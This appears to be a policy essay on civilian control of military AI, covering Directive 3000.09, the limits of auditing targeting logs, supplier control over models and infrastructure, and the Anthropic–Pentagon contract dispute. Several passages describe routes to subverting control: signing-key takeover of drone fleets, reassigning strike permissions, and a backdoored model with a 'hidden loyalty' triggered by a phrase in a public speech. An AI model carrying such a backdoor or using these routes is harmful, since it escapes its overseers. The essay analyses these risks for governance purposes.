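The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon replaced it in 2023 with a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It distinguishes three kinds of weapon by what the operator does:

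- **A semi-autonomous weapon** attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and prioritise them for him.
- **An autonomous weapon** selects and attacks targets by itself after activation.
- **An operator-supervised autonomous weapon** does the same, but an operator can step in and stop the attack.

These definitions depend on who selects the target, which can be hard to determine. A "specific target group" might be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones after a formation that a scout saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected those tanks. A machine can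 also change category without being modified. An Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and counts as semi-autonomous only because its users require an operator to approve each attack.

The directive's best-known rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to deliberate over each one. But the rule lets the operator's superiors decide how much judgement the operator may exercise.

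Some of the directive's other rules give decisions to civilians. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is a military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The under secretaries are civilians, so a civilian can block a weapon at either review. The officials must check, among other things, that the weapon will end an attack or request instructions if it cannot stay within the time and area its commander intended.

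| Requirement | Who acts | Decision it gives a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Design must allow appropriate human judgement | Developers, commanders and operators | None |
| Operators must have clear procedures to switch functions on and off | Developers and operators | None |
| "Relevant personnel" must be able to audit data sources | People the directive does not name | None guaranteed |
| Senior review before development and before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman each time | Whether to have this type of weapon |
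| Waiver of the review for urgent military need | Deputy defence secretary | Whether to skip the review |
| Lawful and careful use in operations | Commanders and operators | None |

The senior review covers types of weapon, so the directive does not require a civilian to approve each use, even in a new crisis, as long as the use stays within what the reviewers accepted. A modified weapon needs a new review if it falls outside the original approval, for instance because its algorithms or intended targets differ substantially. Someone has to judge what counts as substantial. If developers update a weapon every 90 days, the interval the 18th Airborne Corps used for Maven, each change may look too small to report, even if after two years the weapon bears little resemblance to the one the under secretaries approved.

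Many weapons never reach the senior reviewers. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised ones that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against incoming missiles and other equipment. The deputy secretary, another civilian, can also waive the review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, as Breaking Defense (2023) recalled. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified or the deputy secretary had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Congress has since legislated on the notification of waivers, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records. The review gives civilians considerable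 formal power, but there is little public evidence that they have used it.

Maven seems to escape the directive's strongest checks because the directive applies only to weapon systems, and Maven carries no warhead. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software-run process from detection to strike as a weapon system. That would better reflect where the important choices happen, but it would not be enough to bring Maven before the under secretaries. A system in which an operator selects every target is semi-autonomous, so the exemption for semi-autonomous systems would also have to change.

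The distinction will matter more if operators stop selecting targets. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", rather than humans initiating them. Under such a system, a strike goes ahead if the person monitoring it is distracted, whereas a strike that needs his approval does not. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the Pentagon's reply describes present practice and the chapter is about later systems.

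On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, and the update may alter any of the 2023 provisions. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which it defines as a succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The word "lawful" raises the same difficulty as Huntington's "legitimate", because the memorandum does not specify who decides whether an objective is lawful.

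Public discussion of the revision has also focused on accidents. US Senator Gallego (2026) began a list of questions to the Pentagon by asking how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said that humans need confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). A weapon could meet Bradley's standard even if the commander using it had no authority to do so.

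### Whether anyone reads the logs

Software could help civilians oversee officers. Before Maven, analysts sometimes carried printouts between terminals, whereas a digital system can record who saw a target, who approved it and how long the approval took. A civilian official who suspects that officers are ignoring the rules of engagement could check this record instead of relying on what they tell him.

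Feaver's *Armed Servants* offers a way to judge how much this is worth. In simplified form, an officer who weighs the gain from shirking against the risk of getting caught obeys when

*d × s > b*,

where *d* is the probability that civilians detect and punish disobedience, *s* is what the punishment costs him, and *b* is what he gains by disobeying. Suppose that *b* is 10 and *s* is 40, in whatever units measure the things he cares about. He will obey only if *d* is above 10/40, or 25 percent.

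Complete logs might raise *d* to 60 percent. The expected punishment is then 0.6 × 40 = 24, well above the gain of 10, so the officer obeys. This is the argument that AI will strengthen civilian control. But logs lead to punishment only if someone reads them and understands what they show. If reviewers sample 5 percent of decisions at random and recognise 80 percent of the violations among them, they catch 4 percent of all violations. Some of those will go unpunished, so *d* is at most 4 percent. The expected punishment is then at most 0.04 × 40 = 1.6, and the officer disobeys despite the complete logs.

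To deter him at that rate of detection, the punishment would have to exceed 250 instead of 40, which may be more than any court could impose. Otherwise the reviewers would have to read more than 31 percent of all decisions. At the 1,000 decisions an hour the army hopes for, that is at least 313 an hour. If each review takes ten minutes, more than fifty reviewers would have to be at work around the clock to watch a cell of twenty. Oversight would take up the labour that AI saved in targeting, and a defence ministry that bought the system to reduce staff would be reluctant to hire the reviewers.

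The Pentagon may not soon hire fifty people to read targeting logs, since it has had trouble filling ten posts in a division that helps teach its own AI guidelines. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the findings. The division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The people in these posts do not review strikes, and ten projects are a small sample, some of them at an early stage.

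Reviewers can do better than sample at random by having software pick out every strike that an officer approved in under ten seconds or that landed outside the permitted area. This might raise *d* a great deal for violations that someone anticipated. But an officer who knows the search rules can avoid them, perhaps by waiting eleven seconds before approving a strike.

Even random sampling can detect repeated violations. If reviewers have a 4 percent chance of catching each violation, they have an even chance of catching an officer at least once by his seventeenth violation, and about an 87 percent chance by his fiftieth. Sampling would probably expose a unit that routinely ignored the rule about hospitals. It is nearly useless against an officer who plans to disobey only once, with decisive consequences. An officer who helps to overthrow the government may also expect to appoint the reviewers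 afterward, so the prospect of review may not deter him.

Opacity lowers the recognition rate. The 80 percent figure holds only if reviewers can usually tell a violation from a reasonable decision. A log may show that a model drew a box around a building and that an officer clicked on it 18 seconds later, but not why the model scored that building highly or what else the officer knew. If reviewers recognise only one violation in five, even reading half of all decisions gives a *d* of 10 percent, which is still too low to deter the officer in the example. Making the records intelligible would help more than hiring more reviewers.

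Logs should be most useful after a disaster, when investigators already know where to look. During the Iran war, a strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Whatever part software played in that strike, investigators of such an event can spend months on the records of one decision, rather than having to review a thousand decisions an hour. AI could well let civilians see more of conspicuous failures than they ever have, but they will probably see less of ordinary decisions, because the number of decisions will grow faster than the number of people checking them.

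Better detection would help a president planning a self-coup as much as an honest one, because *d* in Feaver's formula is the chance of punishment by whoever holds the logs, whether or not that person is acting lawfully. With a live map of every squad, South Korea's defence minister might have noticed at once that troops sent to the Assembly were holding back, and could have telephoned their commander or replaced him.

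### Leaders who go round their officers

The same software could also let political leaders do without officers' advice. A president who wants military options usually has to ask a general, whose staff may take days and whose lawyers may object. This gives officers considerable influence, which they sometimes abuse, as critics of the military thought they had over Afghanistan under Obama. A civilian leader who could use the software to generate and compare options would be harder for officers to steer.

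A demonstration that Palantir published in 2023 suggests how this might work. An analyst asks an AI assistant about battlefield conditions in ordinary language, receives several proposed courses of action, and moves parts of the chosen plan forward in the same interface. CSIS notes that the demonstration showed capabilities Palantir was still planning. The user is a military analyst, but an aide in a defence secretary's office with the right permissions could ask the same questions and have a plan within hours.

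The aide might get a plan as good as the staff's and still miss the warnings the staff would have given him. An experienced officer can say that the plan will fail, that it is illegal, or that the general who has to carry it out will resign. An AI system might give some of these warnings too, if its developers had trained it to and nobody had switched them off. But officers, unlike an AI system, can also resign or testify before a legislature about the advice they gave, and a leader who knows this has a reason to listen to them even when he would rather not.

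Organisation can also shorten the path. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, which should begin work by 1 October 2027. The project's two leaders report directly to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Such a command needs authority from Congress, but the project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

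None of this is improper in itself. Reporting to a civilian secretary is normal under civilian control, and a line from him to the people building an organisation is different from one to the people who fire its weapons. Congress may also find it easier to question a single headquarters than drone programmes spread across every service. But fewer commanders would have to agree before a large number of drones moved. If one of them objected to an order, there might be no other commander of equal rank whom the leader would have to ask for drones instead.

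A government can keep its officers' advice without giving them a veto. It could require the software to hold an order until a named commander and a legal adviser have each entered an opinion, and let the leader proceed whatever they say. A ship under missile attack could not wait for those opinions, so defensive weapons would need an exception. The delay would matter little for most targets on the first day of a war that follows weeks of planning. The opinions would protect the country only if somebody other than the leader could read them, because a leader can easily ignore a private objection.

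## Who holds each layer of military software and what it lets them do

A government can require its command software to hold an order until a legal adviser has commented on it, but anyone who can edit the software can remove that requirement. Several organisations usually share the ability to change, run or shut down military software. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, American national security agencies do not own the AI infrastructure they work with, because cloud companies built the computing power and AI developers built the models.

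Some of these organisations have only the power to stop, meaning they can make a force or system fail or pause but cannot make it act. A satellite company can leave an army's drones without orders by cutting off the army's internet connection, but it cannot send the drones anywhere. Others have the power to direct, meaning they can make a force or system carry out an action they choose. An engineer who can load new instructions onto the same drones has this power. A supplier with the power to stop could disrupt a lawful war or an unlawful coup, but it could not use the forces for a coup of its own without the power to direct.

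### From source code to testing

Programmers write military software as source code, which the prime contractor (the company with the main contract for a system) usually keeps. Without the source code, an army can run the finished program for years but cannot easily find out how the program works or change it. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House and Senate versions of the 2027 defence policy bill would both make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let a government use a contractor's technical material for its own purposes but not commercially. They are of limited use to an army without engineers who can read the code.

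Source code reveals little about how an AI model will behave, because its behavior depends on the weights, which the developer usually keeps too. Having a copy of the weights gives no control over other copies. A spy who stole the weights of a drone's targeting model could study them for weaknesses but could not use them to command the drones.

Changing a model's behaviour requires training it. The AI developer does most of this training, and a contractor or the military may then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as pictures of one enemy's vehicles. Some armed forces build their own systems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the Israeli and Chinese militaries as the developers of the command tools Lavender and ChatBIT, but names private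 companies, including Palantir, Scale AI and Shield AI, as the developers of several American ones.

After delivery, the quickest way to change a whole fleet of drones is to send them an update, so they need a way to reject updates from the enemy. Engineers commonly use a pair of mathematically linked keys. The supplier uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the update file, and each drone uses a public key to check it. If an enemy alters even one character of the file, the check fails. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the file, but not that a minister approved the update or that it is harmless. If 5,000 drones accept updates signed with the same private key, a person who can use that key could add his own name to the list of people whose orders they carry out, and take command of each drone when it next connects.

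In a command system like Maven, where permissions determine who can approve a strike, an administrator could give a fellow plotter a commander's permissions and lock the real commander out. This would take minutes and may not require a software update. The administrator might be a junior technician or a contractor's employee whom no minister has met.

Control of operational data gives less power to direct the armed forces. Somebody who deletes a hospital from the map makes a strike on it more likely but cannot order one. The armed services collect much of this data themselves, though allied states may supply some of the intelligence, and a company may store the data in a format that only its own software can read.

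The people who test a weapon can keep it from reaching the forces, and by choosing the test sites they also help decide where it will work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon that developers train on many landscapes but test only in temperate parts of Europe. If the developers keep adjusting it to do well in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training covered them.

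The table shows typical arrangements in a country that, like the United States, buys much of its military software from companies. Contracts differ, and the times are approximate.

| Layer | Usual holder | Power it gives | Speed | What the forces can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Prime contractor | Direct, through new versions | Weeks to months | Run the existing program, but not repair it |
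| Model weights | AI developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them | Stop, if the forces have no copy | Minutes | Switch to another model or older software |
| Training and fine-tuning | AI developer, sometimes a contractor or armed service | Direct, by shaping behaviour in advance | Months | Keep the current model as it goes out of date |
| Keys that sign updates | Prime contractor or armed service | Direct and stop | Hours to days | Run the last version they installed |
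| Data centres and chips | Cloud company or armed service | Mainly stop | Minutes | Run smaller models on local computers, or plan by hand |
| Operational data and rights to it | Armed services, intelligence agencies, contractors, allied states | Stop, and partly direct by falsifying data | Minutes to days | Rely on their own sensors and old maps |
| Communications links | Armed service, satellite company or foreign state | Stop | Seconds | Carry out orders they already have |
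| User accounts and permissions | Administrators in an armed service or contractor | Direct and stop | Minutes | Use radio and paper, if they have practised |
| Testing | Armed service and contractor, with civilian approval of some weapons | Stop, before delivery | Months | Use untested software at greater risk |

Civilian ministries seldom hold any of the layers that can take effect within an hour. They write contracts, decide what to buy and approve some weapons, all of which takes months. Legislatures control the money at a similar pace. According to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), the Pentagon buys most of its command software as a recurring service, from the same operations and maintenance accounts that pay for training and repairs. Lackey's employer, Onebrief, sells such software and wants Congress to set money aside for it. The present arrangement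 gives Congress a regular chance to stop paying for a programme it distrusts, but that would be too slow to stop a self-coup.

The software can also lose its funding without anyone intending to stop it. Lackey says the war with Iran drained these accounts, so command tools had to compete with flight hours and maintenance for the remaining money.

### Three ways to run a model

A supplier can influence a model both before and after delivering it. Control before delivery means influencing a system by training or configuring it before the armed forces receive it. Control in operation is the ability to watch, change or stop the system while the forces are using it. The White House memorandum of June 2026 makes a similar distinction between "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and "controllability", the ability to monitor and correct the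 system.

How much control in operation a supplier keeps depends largely on where the model runs. Suppose an army wants a language model to draft plans for strikes. The simplest arrangement is to send each request over the supplier's network to its data centre, where a copy of the model drafts a plan and returns it. The supplier could record or block requests, replace the model overnight, or add instructions that the army's staff never see. It could also close the account, which would stop new plans immediately. It might even have some power to direct, because it could slant the plans, although an officer would still have to accept them.

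Alternatively, the supplier could deliver a fixed copy of the model to a classified government network that the supplier cannot access. The weights then stay the same until the army installs a new version. The supplier cannot read the requests or withdraw the model during a war, but it can decline to provide the next version. Whoever runs the network controls the model in operation, perhaps a military unit or a cloud company whose staff have security clearances. How much influence a developer keeps after delivery became an issue in the American court cases over Anthropic's model Claude.

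The army could also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own computers. Nobody can take the copy back, and the army can fine-tune it however it likes. But it has to find the chips and engineers itself, and its enemies can download the same weights and search for inputs that mislead the model. The developer may be a company in a rival country.

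In each arrangement, a developer outside the army trained the model, and removing the developer's access does not change the model's weights. If the developer trained the model to decline requests to plan attacks on civilians, the copy on the classified network will tend to decline them too. The copy will also have any hidden loyalty that a rogue engineer gave the model. Isolation also prevents the developer from repairing faults it discovers later.

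A plotter could still signal an isolated model with a hidden loyalty by putting a trigger phrase in a public speech. An analyst who pasted the speech into the model for a summary would unknowingly deliver the signal. Testers would be very unlikely to find the phrase by guessing. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^24 six-word sequences, and trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about 32 billion years. Testers could instead examine the weights or fine-tune the model to try to weaken the loyalty, but they would have trouble proving that they had succeeded.

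Testing is better at finding ordinary faults, which nobody has tried to hide. If a fault appears in one of every thousand situations, 3,000 random tests have about a 95 percent chance of exposing it (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). This holds only if the test situations resemble the real ones.

American policy deals most explicitly with control in operation. In the June memorandum, President Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade, materially modify or prevent the use of an AI system the forces depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. A fixed copy on a government network meets much of this requirement. But that copy might still decline some requests because of its training, and the memorandum does not make clear whether that would count as the developer "preventing use". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate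 Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements, so companies and the Pentagon may have to settle this question in negotiations.

### A drone unit that loses its services

How long a force can manage without its suppliers depends on which service it loses. For example, a hypothetical unit has 200 drones, each carrying a camera and a small computer with a model that recognises vehicles. A cloud service combines their video with satellite pictures and proposes plans. An update service sends new software. Radio and satellite links connect the unit to its drones and to headquarters. The unit loses the cloud service first, then the update service as well, and finally the links. The table gives a plausible account of what the unit could still do after an hour, a month or a year in each condition.

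| Time | No cloud service | No cloud or updates | No cloud, updates or links |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | Drones fly and recognise vehicles, and crews plan from their video | The same | Drones in the air finish stored missions, but crews cannot redirect them |
| A month | Crews plan by hand, with more staff or fewer missions | Recognition gets worse as the enemy changes its camouflage | Crews can send drones to fixed targets, but see results only if the drones return |
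| A year | The unit works more slowly, perhaps with its own server | The model misses many targets, and new parts may not work with old software | The unit can do little beyond attacking places it already knows about |

Extra people can do much of what the cloud service did, but they cannot easily replace the updates. The unit can still fight for some time before it needs those updates. If the recognition model lost 5 percent of its remaining accuracy each month, it would keep 54 percent of its original accuracy after a year. The actual rate would depend on how hard the enemy worked to fool the model.

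A licence check could make the loss of the update service affect the drones much sooner. If their software contacts the supplier every 30 days and shuts down when it cannot renew its licence, all 200 drones will be useless within a month, even if their model still works well. A defence ministry should find out about such a check before it signs the contract.

Losing the links does the most damage to civilian control. Drones that carry a stored target can still attack it, but neither the crews nor the government can call them off. A minister who cut a mutinous unit's links might therefore remove the only means of stopping the drones it had already launched. Making drones return to base whenever they lose contact would help against a mutiny, but it would also let an enemy send the whole fleet home by jamming its radios.

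If a supplier withheld its cloud service and updates, this would probably take effect too late to stop an overnight self-coup, as would a strike by technicians. But it could weaken the new rulers if they then had to hold the country for a year. Cutting off satellite links would work faster, as Ukraine's dependence on Starlink has shown in an ordinary war, but even that might come too late to stop drones that no longer need a link.

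### State-owned computers

Governments can reduce their dependence on companies by owning more of these layers. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti used the budget documents to break down the request in *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*: $29.5 billion for supercomputers and AI chips, $12.3 billion for data centres, and $4.2 billion for related equipment such as modular data centres and encryption devices.

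American reports support two of these figures. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the Pentagon wanted $29.5 billion for what it called the AI Arsenal initiative, though in that account the initiative includes building secure data centres as well as filling them with chips. The Pentagon had been paying for scattered clusters of chips and now wanted to manage them together. The remaining $4.2 billion matches a budget line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, which had never received money before, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*.

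The administration put the $46 billion in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. Even Republicans had doubts about this strategy, which House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time infusions of cash would not be enough to rebuild the forces, and it moved nearly $69 billion of the requests into the ordinary defence bill. MeriTalk lists munitions, autonomous systems and missile defence among the priorities the bill would fund, but does not mention AI data centres.

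*Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that House Republicans offered a smaller package in July, with $60 billion for defence, and that the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections. On 18 November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it was still an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes for the full sum, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. By early December the effort appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*, with Democrats due to take control of Congress in January. The Pentagon will not get the $46 billion unless Congress finds another way to provide it.

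The money would have bought computers and buildings, but companies would still have owned most of the models that ran in them. Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been leasing land on its bases to private companies that want to build data centres. A company can control everything inside such a data centre even if soldiers guard the site. Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026) reports that the House defence spending bill calls for closer scrutiny of these projects.

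Full state ownership would transfer control from companies to whoever runs the state's system. This would reduce dependence on suppliers, but it may make disobedience or misuse easier. If a military data centre under a general and thirty administrators held the only copy of the army's planning model, no company could switch it off during a war, but the general could refuse to show a civilian minister its records. A president could also replace the administrators with loyalists and use the model to plan the arrest of his opponents, and no supplier would be able to notice.

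*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry about people inside AI companies. It examines advanced systems that a company uses internally without releasing them. Such use could give a few employees the exclusive access that Forethought warns about, and let them accumulate power undetected. Stix and colleagues note that many of these concerns would remain if a government partly nationalised the companies. Secrecy laws might worsen them, because an employee who exposed an abuse in a classified data centre could go to prison.

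The June memorandum does little to prevent this. It requires the "Federal Government" to know about and approve changes that companies make to military AI, but does not specify whose approval counts, so it could come from a colonel, a political appointee or the president's staff. A legislature that wanted accountable civilians to hold this power would have to name an office and make sure its own investigators could inspect that office's work.

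### One supplier or several

A government can also depend less on any one company by buying from several. In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to change their procurement so that they can quickly adopt the best models from several companies. Suppose that any one of three suppliers can do the whole job, and that each has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, whether through bankruptcy, sabotage or a quarrel with the government. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.05^3, or about once in 8,000 years.

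Adding a second and third supplier can also increase the risk of losing a system. Suppose one company provides the model, another the cloud service and a third the satellite link, and the system needs all three. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing the system is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14 percent. A minister therefore needs to know which suppliers could replace which, as well as how many there are. Even three AI developers that could replace one another may all fail on the same day if they rent chips from the same cloud company.

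Replacing a supplier also takes time. Instructions that staff wrote for the old model may produce odd results from the new one, and somebody has to test the new model before people rely on it. Since January 2019, the Pentagon has required its major programmes to use a modular open systems approach, which means building weapons and software from parts with standard connections so that a buyer can replace one part without redesigning the rest. A Government Accountability Office official says the Pentagon is behind in applying this approach, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill*.

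The White House seems to expect delays too. The memorandum directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Where national security requires it, they may keep such a company for up to a year, but they must report each exception to two of the president's assistants. The memorandum does not require them to inform Congress, which might want to know that the armed forces depend on a company the government has judged unreliable.

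Using several suppliers also limits what a hidden loyalty could achieve. If a country divides 900 drones equally among three developers, a plotter inside one of them could take over 300 drones instead of all 900, but there are now three companies where a plotter could be working. The division makes the country safer if a coup would need most of the drones, but less safe if 300 would be enough to seize the parliament.

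Competition among suppliers also makes it easier for a government to get software for unlawful purposes. A president who wants software for an operation against the opposition may be unable to get it if the country's only supplier refuses, but with five suppliers he needs only one to agree. Keeping a single supplier for this reason would be a mistake, since the same company could also block a lawful war. A legislature could instead require the government to report promptly whenever a supplier refuses a request on legal grounds, and to name the company that took over the work.

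## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, refused an "all lawful uses" contract clause that the Pentagon wanted. Such a clause lets the military use an AI product for anything the law permits, but Anthropic wanted to keep two limits of its own. Within days of the refusal, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts, and won in one and lost in the other. The court records contain unusually detailed evidence about how much control a developer keeps over a model that the armed forces already use.

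### From first use to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), which recounts the history of the dispute. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

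These two bans caused no dispute at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

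Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued against mass surveillance, saying that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

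Michael later cited two incidents as reasons to distrust the company. At a meeting on 4 December, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Lin found no evidence of what worried the executive, or that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop the operation. Amodei had since told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

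Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's business, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government make companies put defence orders first. The threat to compel supply implied that the Pentagon needed Claude, which was hard to reconcile with the threat to exclude Anthropic as too dangerous to use.

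Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation. He also forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have covered work unrelated to defence.

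### Two laws and two rulings

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets a department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on national-security grounds. Hegseth signed designations under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic had to challenge them separately.

The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. The legal website Lawfare traces the law to an attack in which a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into the Pentagon's classified networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which dates from 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product.

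Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February, and struck it down on 27 August. She held that § 3252 concerns covert hostile acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure would do, but the record contains no evidence that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract.

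The timing of Michael's emails also weakened the government's case. His assessment of 2 March called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he wrote to Amodei about their latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department remained free to choose another supplier.

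Anthropic challenged the second designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.) MeriTalk reported that the ruling left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but still able to work for other agencies.

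The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Karen Henderson dissented, although some press reports attribute the majority's words to Henderson. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but reasoned that its motives don't matter. Henderson replied that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" further than Congress meant, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

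| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism, Lin found | Because Anthropic refused a contract term, the majority found |
| Did the skipped procedures matter? | Yes | No, the majority called the error harmless |
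| Result | Struck down | Upheld, pending a request for rehearing |

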